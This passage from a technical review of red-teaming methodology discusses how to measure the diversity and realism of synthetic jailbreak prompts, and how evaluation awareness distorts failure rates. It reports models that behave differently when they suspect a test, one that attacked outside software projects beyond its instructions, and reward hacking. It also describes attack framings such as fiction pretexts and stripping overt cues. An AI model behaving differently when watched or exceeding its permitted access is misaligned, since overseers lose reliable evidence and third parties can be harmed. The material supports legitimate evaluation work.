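The contrast between 3 and 134 distinct attacks at nearly the same success rate is strong evidence that the objective matters. But the count depends on how often a generator succeeds as well as how varied its attacks are. Jailbreak-R1, which had not trained against this target, succeeded only about 75 times, and nearly every success was a distinct attack. It might have been the most varied generator if it had succeeded more often. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of successful prompts from each generator before counting distinct attacks.

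Variety can also increase before it falls. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes an attack generator that was rewarded only for success while the target model learned to resist it. Tava measured the average embedding distance between prompts written for the same harmful request. In two of three runs, this distance first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value. After 24 updates, it had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value in all three runs, while success against the original target model had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. An evaluator who checked only early in training could have concluded that the prompts were becoming more varied.

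The final figures are somewhat uncertain because Tava ended training after seeing low values in all three runs. In one run, the spread had earlier recovered from 66% to 83% within two updates. Tuning for success also doesn't always cause such a large loss of diversity. In the study by Hu and colleagues described earlier, it reduced the number of topics only slightly.

### Narrowness in ordinary chat models

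Many evaluators ask a chat model for attack prompts without training it to write attacks. These models can produce a narrow range of prompts because developers train them to favour the kinds of answers people prefer when comparing pairs. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour the more conventional of two equally correct answers, so a model that learned their preferences perfectly would still be biased towards convention. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) adds that this training improves problem solving but makes a model's output less varied across many responses.

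*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study that traced the loss of variety to preference training, after finding that models kept their variety while learning from example answers. After preference training, all of a model's answers had roughly the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That figure alone is weak evidence of a problem, since a well-informed model should give the same answer every time to a question that has only one right answer.

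Model families also differ in the stage at which variety falls. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the human text they are supposed to match. An evaluator therefore has to measure the variety of the generator in use rather than assume it has collapsed.

The generator's instructions can also narrow its output. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou et al., 2025) argues that prompts rewritten from a list of seed requests stay close to the seeds in meaning, however much the wording changes. Its own pipeline starts from descriptions of invented people instead. The pipeline then favours prompts that succeed against all six of its small target models, which could narrow the set again by removing attacks that work against only one of them.

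### Measures that need no real prompts

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. For each prompt, the evaluator computes a BLEU score with the rest of the dataset as the reference texts, and then averages the scores:

$$\text{self-BLEU}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}\left(x_i,\{x_j:j\neq i\}\right).$$

A high self-BLEU score means the prompts share many words and phrases, so researchers often report 1 minus self-BLEU as the diversity score. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses a word-overlap score as its main measure to match earlier work on automated red teaming. This makes results easier to compare but doesn't show that word overlap reflects differences in tactics. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, adds two embedding-based measures, one of which captures how differently the attacks alter their seed prompts.

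Mean embedding distance measures differences in meaning. If $e_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$, then

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right).$$

This measure, $D$, barely changes once a dataset contains more than a few kinds of prompt. Suppose a large set contains $m$ equally common kinds, with a distance of 0 within a kind and 1 between kinds. $D$ is then about $1-1/m$, which is 0.90 for 10 kinds and 0.99 for 100.

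The Vendi score avoids this by estimating an effective number of different items. The evaluator puts the similarity of every pair in an $n\times n$ matrix $K$, with 1s on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of $K/n$. The score is

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\mu_i\ln\mu_i\right).$$

In the same example, the score is 10 for 10 kinds and 100 for 100 kinds. With real prompts, the score depends on how the evaluator measures similarity, so it has no fixed relation to the number of tactics.

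Cluster counts are easy to report but sensitive to the clustering method. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, applied three clustering methods to metaphors that 15 models had written about each of 12 topics. They found between 4 and 52 clusters, depending on the topic, method and settings.

A count also ignores how common each cluster is. Suppose the generator that overuses the novelist's request does so in 900 of 1,000 prompts and divides the other 100 equally among 20 framings. The set has 21 framings, but if $p_c$ is the share of prompts in group $c$, the effective number is only

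$$\exp\left(-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c\right)\approx1.9.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped 750 metaphors about time by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and many other comparisons appeared a few times each. The effective number of groups was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 without the responses that offered several metaphors at once. An evaluator should therefore report the share of the largest group as well as the number of groups.

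An evaluator can also sort prompts into a table of harm categories and attack styles and count the filled cells. Wang and colleagues used 14 categories and 11 styles, for 154 cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, a reward-maximising generator filled 58% of the cells, a GFlowNet filled 74%, and their own method filled 96%. Their method rewards the generator for writing the requested combination, so it optimises something close to the measure they report.

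To check whether the result depended on one judge, they had another language model relabel the attack styles. Their combined score for harmfulness and coverage fell by 2% to 10%, but their method stayed ahead on all three target models. They left a systematic test of other taxonomies to future work. A cell also counts as filled whether it holds one prompt or 500, even if its only prompt draws a mostly harmless response.

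Diversity results can differ even for the same method. *OpenRT* (2026), a software framework for red teaming, gives Rainbow Teaming a diversity score below 0.001 because its prompts were virtually identical. Yet Rainbow Teaming is designed to fill a table of topics and styles, and Kwon and colleagues counted 33 distinct attacks from it. The implementations and measures differ, so neither result shows how varied the method is in general. *OpenRT* also shows that a method can succeed without much variety, since one with a diversity score of 0.174 succeeded in 97.5% of attempts against GPT-5.2.

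### Similar embedding diversity, different vocabulary

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human answers from a dataset of about 15,000 questions and requests with answers from 12 language models. The mean embedding distance between 5,000 random sentences was 0.971 for people and averaged 0.951 for the models, which they describe as a modest difference.

The gap may be larger than the scale makes it look. In the idealised example with equally common kinds, 0.951 corresponds to about 20 kinds and 0.971 to about 35. Real sentences don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows why a difference of 0.02 near the top of the scale can matter. The scores are probably also close because people and models answered the same requests, so much of the distance between two random sentences comes from differences in subject.

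Vocabulary separated the sources more clearly. Heaps' law describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a collection:

$$V(n)=Kn^\beta.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $V(n)$ the number of different words. A larger $\beta$ means that new words keep appearing for longer. For human text, Schaffelder and Gatt estimated $K=12.51$ and $\beta=0.618$, and for GPT-4o, $K=21.00$ and $\beta=0.557$. Their fitted curves give these vocabulary sizes:

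| Tokens of text | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 890 | About 980 |
| 1,000,000 | About 64,000 | About 46,000 |

GPT-4o has the larger vocabulary up to around 4,700 tokens, and human text has the larger vocabulary after that. An evaluator who compares 100 short prompts could therefore conclude that the model's vocabulary is larger, even though the human vocabulary would be much larger in a bigger sample. Typing errors and unusual names also add to the human vocabulary, so its faster growth doesn't necessarily mean more varied ideas.

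A third comparison, based on self-BLEU, is harder to interpret. Schaffelder and Gatt report scores of 89.15 for people and 79.60 for models, where higher scores mean less repetition. The main text describes a comparison between responses, but an appendix lists the same human score as diversity within individual responses. If the appendix is right, length may explain part of the gap, because the models' responses averaged 243 tokens and the human ones 79, and longer texts have more room for repetition.

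### Measures that compare synthetic prompts with real ones

Precision and recall, in the form most researchers now use, measure fidelity and diversity separately. Let $X_1,\ldots,X_N$ be the embeddings of the real prompts and $Y_1,\ldots,Y_M$ those of the synthetic ones. The evaluator draws a ball around each real prompt that reaches its $k$th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of synthetic prompts that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real prompts that fall inside at least one ball drawn around a synthetic prompt, where each ball reaches that prompt's $k$th nearest synthetic neighbour.

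Recall has a weakness that matters for generated text. A strange prompt far from all the others gets a huge ball, which can take in real prompts that the generator never came close to writing. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, therefore proposed two measures that use only the balls around real prompts. If $B_i$ is the ball around real prompt $i$, then

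$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[Y_j\in B_i],\qquad
\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{some }Y_j\in B_i].$$

Density is the average number of balls that each synthetic prompt falls in, divided by $k$. Coverage is the share of real prompts whose ball contains at least one synthetic prompt.

A few points on a line show the difference. Suppose the real prompts are at 0, 1 and 2 (role-play) and at 10 and 11 (encoded text). With $k=1$, every real ball has a radius of 1. The generator writes three role-play prompts, at 0.5, 1.2 and 1.8. Each lies inside two real balls, so density is $6/3=2$. The balls around 0, 1 and 2 each contain a synthetic prompt and those around 10 and 11 do not, so coverage is $3/5=0.6$. Now suppose the generator also writes a piece of nonsense at 22:

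| | Three role-play prompts | With the nonsense added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Density | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The nonsense prompt's nearest synthetic neighbour is at 1.8, so its ball reaches from 1.8 to 42.2 and contains both encoded prompts. Recall rises to 100%, although the generator still can't write encoded text. Coverage doesn't change.

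Naeem and colleagues also worked out what to expect when the two distributions are identical. Average density is 1, and average coverage is

$$1-\frac{(N-1)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)\cdots(M+N-k)},$$

which approaches $1-1/2^k$ for large samples of equal size. With $k=1$ it is only 0.5, so the 0.6 above would not be a poor score, and five real prompts are too few for anything but illustration. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k=5$ with 10,000 items of each kind, for an expected coverage of 0.969.

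The formula also shows that an evaluator can raise coverage by generating more prompts. With 200 real prompts and $k=1$, a perfect generator averages about 50% coverage with 200 synthetic prompts and 91% with 2,000. Evaluators should therefore compare generators' coverage using the same number of prompts from each.

Coverage can help in the earlier example, where the generator never writes prompts from a family that makes up 2% of real attacks. With 500 real and 500 synthetic prompts and $k=5$, coverage would fall only from about 97% to 95%. But about 25 real prompts would be uncovered, including 10 from the missing family, so someone who read those 25 would probably notice. This works only if the reference sample has enough prompts from the family. If it has five or fewer, the fifth nearest real neighbour of each belongs to another family, so its ball stretches towards that family and may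 include synthetic prompts from it. That would make the missing family look covered.

Alpha-precision and beta-recall look at how typical the prompts are. Let $P_\alpha$ be the share of synthetic prompts inside the smallest ball that holds a share $\alpha$ of the real ones. If the distributions match, half of the synthetic prompts should lie in the ball holding the most typical half of the real prompts, and so on for every $\alpha$. The overall score is

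$$1-2\int_0^1|P_\alpha-\alpha|\,d\alpha.$$

A generator that writes only the most typical real prompt has $P_\alpha=1$ for every $\alpha$ above zero, so it scores 0 even though that prompt is realistic. Beta-recall takes the most typical share $\beta$ of the synthetic prompts and finds each real prompt's nearest neighbour among them. $R_\beta$ is the share of real prompts whose nearest neighbour falls inside the real prompt's ball. The same integral, with $R_\beta$ and $\beta$ in place of $P_\alpha$ and $\alpha$, gives the overall score.

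### How the measures do on simple tests

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures on artificial data with known right answers. Besides the three pairs above, these were precision cover and recall cover, which ignore regions with very little probability; symmetric precision and recall, which take the lower of two versions of each score; and probabilistic precision and recall, which give partial credit that falls with distance.

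Four of their tests concern missing or invented kinds of data. In two of them, the real data have ten clusters and the generator loses nine, either one at a time or by all nine shrinking together. Fidelity should stay the same and diversity should fall. In another, the generator starts with one of five real clusters, gains the other four, and then invents five that don't exist. Diversity should rise, and fidelity should fall once the invented clusters appear. In the last, the generator replaces two separate clusters with one wide cluster that covers both. Each cell shows whether the fidelity measure and then the diversity measure behaved correctly:

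| Pair | Lost one at a time | Shrinking together | Missing, then invented | Two merged into one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | Pass, pass | Pass, fail | Pass, pass | Pass, fail |
| Density and coverage | Pass, pass | Fail, pass | Pass, fail | Pass, fail |
| Alpha-precision and beta-recall | Fail, fail | Fail, fail | Fail, fail | Pass, fail |
| Precision cover and recall cover | Fail, fail | Fail, pass | Fail, fail | Pass, fail |
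| Symmetric precision and recall | Fail, pass | Fail, fail | Fail, fail | Pass, fail |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | Pass, pass | Pass, pass | Pass, pass | Pass, fail |

Räisä and colleagues use the term "mode collapse" for their merging test, which every diversity measure failed. With attack prompts, the main worry is that the generator will concentrate on a few tactics, and the tests in which clusters disappear or shrink are closer to that problem. Coverage and probabilistic recall passed both of those tests.

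Probabilistic recall scores moved in the right direction but often missed the correct values in separate tests of extreme cases. In both lost-cluster tests, coverage came close to 1 when the distributions matched, but probabilistic recall did not. Probabilistic recall is therefore better suited to comparing generators than to judging whether one is good enough. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can support that kind of absolute judgement.

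No measure reliably detected a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones, which matters for attack prompts because an attack tactic might change only a small part of an embedding. All the measures' scores also kept changing as the datasets grew beyond 1,000 items, and few evaluators have that many real attacks. The best diversity measure, probabilistic recall, behaved correctly in only 7 of 14 tests of direction.

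Räisä and colleagues answer three objections to their tests. They defend artificial data against the complaint that they are unrealistic by arguing that simple tests isolate one problem at a time, and that a measure that fails them is unlikely to work in harder cases. They also argue that the measures fail so many tests that removing a few that others consider irrelevant or flawed would not change the conclusion. Finally, they agree that an imperfect measure can be useful, provided its users know how it fails and whether that failure could arise in their data.

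Their position is a convincing warning against trusting a single score, but not all of the failures carry over to prompts. For example, every measure failed to distinguish whole numbers from continuous ones, which matters for a table of ages but hardly for text embeddings. An evaluator can run a more relevant test by deleting one known family at a time from a set of real attacks and checking which measures change.

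### How collapse hides

Reading prompts one at a time won't reveal collapse. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, a collapsed generator's outputs can all score highly because each one is good on its own. A reviewer could approve all 900 novelist prompts. A language model judge may notice the repetition, but only if it is told to assess the variety of the whole set.

Random changes to surface details can also raise diversity scores. A program with one role-play template, 40 occupations and 50 cities can produce 2,000 different prompts that all test the same tactic. Paraphrasing hides the repetition even better. "I'm a novelist and need a fake headline for chapter three" and "My screenplay opens with an invented news story" have no words in common, but both use fiction as the excuse. Self-BLEU would score them as completely different, and an embedding might separate books from films without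 capturing the shared tactic. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that prompts far apart in edit distance or embedding distance are not necessarily different attacks.

Removing near-copies doesn't solve this problem, although they do make a sample less informative than its size suggests, and AdvBench contains them too. The evaluator needs people to label the tactic in a random sample of prompts without seeing which tactic the generator was supposed to use. It also helps to replace names, places and occupations with neutral words before computing the diversity scores. If diversity then falls sharply, much of it came from those details.

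A full taxonomy can hide the same problem. A generator could write one role-play for each of 14 harm categories, then add slang, a misspelling, a historical date or a technical term to create versions that a judge assigns to different styles. All 154 cells might be full even though every prompt depends on the role-play. The evaluator can check for this by removing the added feature and running the target model again. If the misspelled prompts work just as well with correct spelling, they are not evidence about misspelling as a tactic.

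Another check is to train a copy of the target model to refuse the prompts from one cell and then test it on the others. If it refuses prompts from every cell, the prompts may all exploit the same weakness. The evaluator must also test the copy on harmless requests, since it may have learned to refuse everything.

Similarity scores need a baseline as well, because prompts written from the same instructions will be alike even when their ideas differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models give repetitive answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined that evidence and found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas already exceeded the paper's similarity threshold of 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded it two to three times as often, so answering the same request accounts for much of the similarity but not all of it. For attack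 prompts, a better baseline would be the similarity of prompts that different people write from the same policy text.

A diversity measure that uses only synthetic prompts also can't detect which kinds of real attacks are missing. Suppose a generator's prompts use 50 tactics equally often but never use encoded text. Those prompts could have a higher Vendi score than the real attacks, even if encoded text causes most of the target model's failures.

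### Estimating what the generator has not yet shown

The Good–Turing estimate uses tactics that appear only once to predict how often new ones will turn up. If $f_1$ is the number of tactics seen exactly once in $n$ prompts, the estimated chance that the next prompt uses an unseen tactic is

$$\hat p_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose people label 1,000 synthetic prompts and find 12 tactics that appear once each. The estimated chance that the next prompt uses a new tactic is $12/1{,}000=1.2\%$. This works because a prompt removed at random has a tactic missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the 12 prompts with a unique tactic, which has a probability of 1.2%. If the generator keeps writing in the same way, about 12 of the next 1,000 prompts should use tactics that were not in the original set.

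The estimate assumes that the generator writes each prompt independently. If its instructions include earlier prompts and tell it to avoid repeating them, new tactics will appear at a different rate. The result also depends on the labels, because a labeller who gives the same tactic several names creates extra tactics that seem to appear only once. With a count of just 12, chance alone could easily have produced 8 or 16.

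The 1.2% estimate describes only the generator's own output. It would be the same even if 30% of real attacks used tactics that the generator never writes. A completely collapsed generator would get an even lower estimate of zero, because if all 1,000 prompts use one tactic, no tactic appears exactly once. A low value therefore means that generating more prompts in the same way will reveal little, but it doesn't show that the dataset is complete.

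The evaluator can apply the same formula to the reference sample. If 400 real attacks include 60 tactics that each appear only once, about 15% of further attacks from that source should use new tactics. This is more useful because it shows how incomplete the real sample is, but it doesn't account for attacks that never reach the collection.

### Comparing several generators

Using several generators can reveal tactics that one of them misses, but agreement between them is poor evidence that the set is complete. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If two generators find $n_A$ and $n_B$ tactics and share $m$ of them, the same method estimates the total as

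$$\hat N=\frac{n_A n_B}{m}.$$

Suppose generator A finds 48 tactics, generator B finds 40, and 32 appear in both. The estimated total is $48\times40/32=60$, and the two generators have found 56 between them, so the search looks nearly finished.

That conclusion requires the generators to find tactics independently. Two generators trained on the same web pages and public jailbreak collections, with similar preference training, will tend to find the same tactics and miss the same ones. If real attackers use 200 tactics and these models readily write only 60 of them, the estimate would be close to 60. *Artificial Hivemind* found that models from different families sometimes produced the same long phrases, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

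Mixing generators can still help. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers from one model or from four, then measured its perplexity on unseen human answers. The average was 8.3 without fine-tuning, 11.0 after training on one model's answers, 6.9 with four models' answers, and 4.3 with human answers. The single source was Llama-3.1-8B itself, so part of the improvement from one source to four may have come from training on other models' text rather than from the number of sources.

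To compare attack generators, Kwon and colleagues trained a separate copy of the target model to refuse each generator's attacks, then attacked each copy with prompts from the other generators. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still succeeded 22.5% of the time against the copy trained on the standard GFlowNet's attacks, while the standard GFlowNet's prompts succeeded only 0.03% of the time against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. This suggests that Stable-GFlowNet's attacks cover most of what the standard GFlowNet finds, as well as attacks it misses, which a count of clusters could not show. However, both generators started from the same small model and trained against the same target, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that neither would write.

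An evaluator with a reference sample can instead list which real attack families each generator reaches. If three generators each cover 70% of the families, together they might cover from 70% to 100%. Families that every generator misses need prompts from another source, such as human red-teamers or a generator given examples of those families.

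## Checking whether the prompts can be told from real requests

Even a varied set of prompts can give the wrong failure rate because of evaluation awareness. A target model that detects signs of a test may refuse a request it would have answered for a real user, and writing more prompts of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

Let $a$ be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, $h_0$ its failure rate on the prompts it takes for real, and $h_1$ its failure rate on the ones it recognises. The measured failure rate is then

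$$(1-a)h_0+a\,h_1.$$

Suppose two models each fail on 4% of the prompts they take for real and on 1% of those they recognise as tests. If the first recognises 10% of the test prompts and the second recognises 50%, their measured failure rates are 3.7% and 2.5%. Both would fail 4% of the time in use if they never mistook a real request for a test, even though the second looks safer on the test prompts.

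Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model in September, notes that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. OpenAI suggests treating such results much like results from contaminated tests, meaning tests the model saw during training.

OpenAI also measures what it calls metagaming, which is any reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This is broader than evaluation awareness, and OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that an evaluator can label it without working out whether the model believes it is in a test.

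### Evidence from recent models

The problem became widely known in October 2025, when *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. In one test, it told the researchers that it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening.

A model's remark that it is being tested doesn't prove that recognising the test changes what it does. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, gives second-hand figures from an experiment that addresses this more directly. Researchers suppressed internal signals in Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests. The model then mentioned being tested in 0% to 40% of cases, down from about 80%, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing the signals may have affected the model in other ways too, so reduced recognition might not account for the whole rise.

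OpenAI used a deployment simulation like the one by Williams and colleagues to measure how often GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated. The simulation used 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, but several models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may come from differences between models.

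OpenAI therefore puts more weight on a second check. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This is a good result for the simulation, but Sol may miss clues that Astra notices, since Sol's reasoning showed awareness much less often on these tasks.

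Astra's expressed awareness of being tested does not seem to explain its better behaviour. It received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. Astra could still have recognised some of those tasks as tests without saying so in its reasoning.

Recognition was much more common in tests that outside evaluators had designed to tempt the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and its short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

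The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had the opposite difficulty, because its simulation did produce misbehaviour. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled this out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has recognised the environment as simulated, these runs are weak evidence of how it would behave in deployment. But UK AISI notes that in past incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

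OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always be aware of tests. Two models are thin evidence for that forecast, but greater evaluation awareness does make the unchanged scores harder to interpret. In the invented example above, a model that scored 2.5% while recognising 50% of the prompts had a failure rate of 4% on prompts it took for real. If a later model scored the same 2.5% while recognising 70%, that rate would be 6%.

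These figures cover only the awareness that models express. In an update to its auditing tool Petri, Anthropic reduced the number of scenarios in which target models said they were being tested. It expects unspoken awareness to have fallen as well, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

### Overt wording in AdvBench and HarmBench

An attack prompt can be unrealistic in its wording alone. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined the widely used AdvBench and HarmBench datasets. They expect real attacks to have three properties:

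- Ulterior intent: the attacker hides a harmful purpose behind a request that looks harmless.
- Careful crafting: the attacker designs the request to get past safety filters.
- Being out-of-distribution: the request differs from what ordinary users send.

Golchin and Wetter then listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the combined datasets. Many were overt cues, such as "steal", "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught". They argue that even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves this way. When they removed such cues from the requests but kept the harmful intent, all the models they tested refused far less often.

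A low attack success rate on these datasets may partly reflect how models react to alarming words. A model may refuse a request containing "steal" because the word makes the harm obvious, then answer a reworded version because it no longer notices the harm. This can happen without the model suspecting a test, so it is a different problem from evaluation awareness.

The datasets also contain many near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt in the dataset reached a set threshold. They compared each dataset with an equal number of problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were duplicated, compared with about 6% of the maths problems. Over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were still duplicated at 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99. HarmBench was much more varied, with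 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of an equal number of maths problems.

How the datasets were made may explain some of this difference. Zou and colleagues, who released AdvBench in 2023, gave a handful of examples to a language model without safety training and had it write the AdvBench requests. Mazeika and colleagues wrote most of HarmBench by hand in 2024, drawing on AI companies' usage policies. Two datasets are too few to show that machine writing caused the repetition. Still, AdvBench is a synthetic dataset that many evaluators treat as a standard.

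The maths problems should be an easy baseline for AdvBench to beat, since, as Golchin and Wetter point out, nobody expects them to be as inventive as attacks. But the comparison also puts AdvBench at a disadvantage, because each maths problem describes a situation with its own people and quantities, while AdvBench's prompts are one-line commands that often begin in similar ways. This raises the prompts' similarity even when their requests differ, which could account for many of the matches at 0.85 but is unlikely to explain those at 0.99.

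Golchin and Wetter compare the datasets with the three properties they attribute to real attackers, not with attack traffic. They cite ten works for these properties, published between 1984 and 2022. One examines attacks on chatbots by people paid to attempt them. The others mostly deal with social engineering, attacks on spam filters and image classifiers, and ways of detecting unusual inputs. These works give good reason to expect that some attackers hide their purpose, but they can't show how many people who attack chatbots do so.

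The evidence from chat logs is more mixed. Some of the requests that Kim and colleagues found in WildChat were disguised with a respectable purpose. But Creo and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks looked much like ordinary chats on most of their measures. WildChat users also pasted the same few templates thousands of times, so near-duplicates don't make a dataset unlike real traffic.

The third property is also hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Golchin and Wetter define it as a difference from everyday prompts, but duplication measures how similar the prompts are to one another. Kaur found that these same two datasets differ greatly from ordinary queries, so they have the property by that definition. A request that hides its purpose well should look ordinary, so an attack with the first property will often lack the third.

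The study establishes that both datasets have a recognisable style and that refusals depend heavily on it. An evaluator has to check that style against the reference sample to find out whether real attackers share it.

### Realistic first messages in unrealistic conversations

Better wording may not be enough when a test runs over many turns. In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to make Petri's audits more realistic by improving the simulated user's messages. They describe the results in *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*.

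They first built generators that imitate WildChat users. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of the opening message in each of many WildChat conversations, then trained two base models to turn a description back into the original message. Instead of training a third base model, Llama 3.1 405B, they gave it many pairs of descriptions and messages as examples in its prompt.

The researchers tested the generators on descriptions of 100 held-out WildChat messages. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 each real message beside a generated one with the same description and asked it to pick the real one. Opus picked the generated message far more often for all three generators than for Haiku when the researchers simply asked Haiku to write a realistic message. The generators did worse on 45 coding requests from one researcher's own work, both at passing for real and at following the description,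 so what they had learned from WildChat only partly carried over.

The researchers then gave the Llama generator to Petri's auditor, the model that plays the user. They ran ten audits for each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the audits with 25 real WildChat conversations in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation. The realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the synthetic item as the real one, rose from 23% to 47% for the first message when the auditor had the generator. That is close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart, but the rate did not improve for whole audits.

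Part of the reason is simply that long conversations give a judge more to go on. If each message had a 5% chance of containing something artificial, independently of the others, a 30-message conversation would contain at least one such message 79% of the time. But the judge's written reasoning pointed mainly to features of the whole conversation. The researchers sorted the clues it gave when it correctly identified an audit into three kinds:

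| Clue | What the judge noticed |
|---|---|
| Unrealistic user behaviour | Someone supposedly in crisis writes long, coherent messages |
| Clean narrative arc | The conversation escalates in neat steps, as if the user were testing the model's reasoning |
| Harmful content | The subject is sensitive in a way that suggests a safety test |

With the generator, the judge cited unrealistic behaviour in 7% of audits, down from 21%, but it still often cited the other two reasons. A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer, so these counts are a guide to what to fix, not a full explanation of the judge's answers.

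The judge also sometimes mistook a real conversation for the test. Its stated reasons in those cases still often included harmful content, but rarely a neat storyline or unrealistic behaviour. A neat storyline is therefore a better sign of a synthetic conversation than harmful content, and the researchers suggest working on it next.

The judge's suspicion of harmful content matters for testing attack prompts, because real attacks are harmful too. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that earlier studies had trouble removing awareness caused by the task itself, even in a realistic environment. An evaluator can't remove the harmful request from an attack prompt, because the test depends on it.

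Fortunately, a clue that real attacks share does much less damage. Suppose the target model also takes a share $b$ of real attacks for tests, and that $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the same for real and synthetic prompts. The error in the measured failure rate is then

$$(a-b)(h_1-h_0).$$

If the model in the earlier example classifies 50% of synthetic attacks and 40% of real ones as tests, it scores 2.5% on the synthetic attacks and 2.8% on the real ones. The evaluator needs the model to classify both kinds of prompt as tests at about the same rate, which is easier than reducing that rate to zero.

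Greater realism doesn't always change the measured behaviour. In a follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but there was no significant change in the rate of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task properly. Awareness of being tested may have had little effect on this behaviour, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise for any effect to show.

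### Running a pairwise test

An evaluator can adapt these comparisons to attack prompts as follows.

1. Draw synthetic prompts at random and pair each with a real attack on the same topic, in the same language and of similar length and severity. The people who rate severity should not know which prompts are synthetic.
2. Ask people and several models which item in each pair is real, without telling them anything about the source. Include the target model among the judges.
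3. Show every pair to each model in both orders, and randomise the order for people.
4. Add control pairs, some with an obviously synthetic prompt and some with two real attacks from different sources.
5. Run the test on first messages, on later messages and on whole conversations, and report each result separately.
6. Report the win rate for each judge and attack family, with a margin of error.

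If the pairs aren't matched on severity, even real attacks can look like tests. Suppose a judge always picks the more harmful item as the test and guesses when both are equally harmful. If an evaluator compares attacks with a random sample of a chat log in which 90% of the conversations are harmless, real attacks would win only 5% of the time (half of the remaining 10%). The control pairs with two real attacks reveal this kind of bias. If attacks from recent traffic win only 40% of the time against forum jailbreaks, a synthetic set that also wins 40% has done as well as real data.

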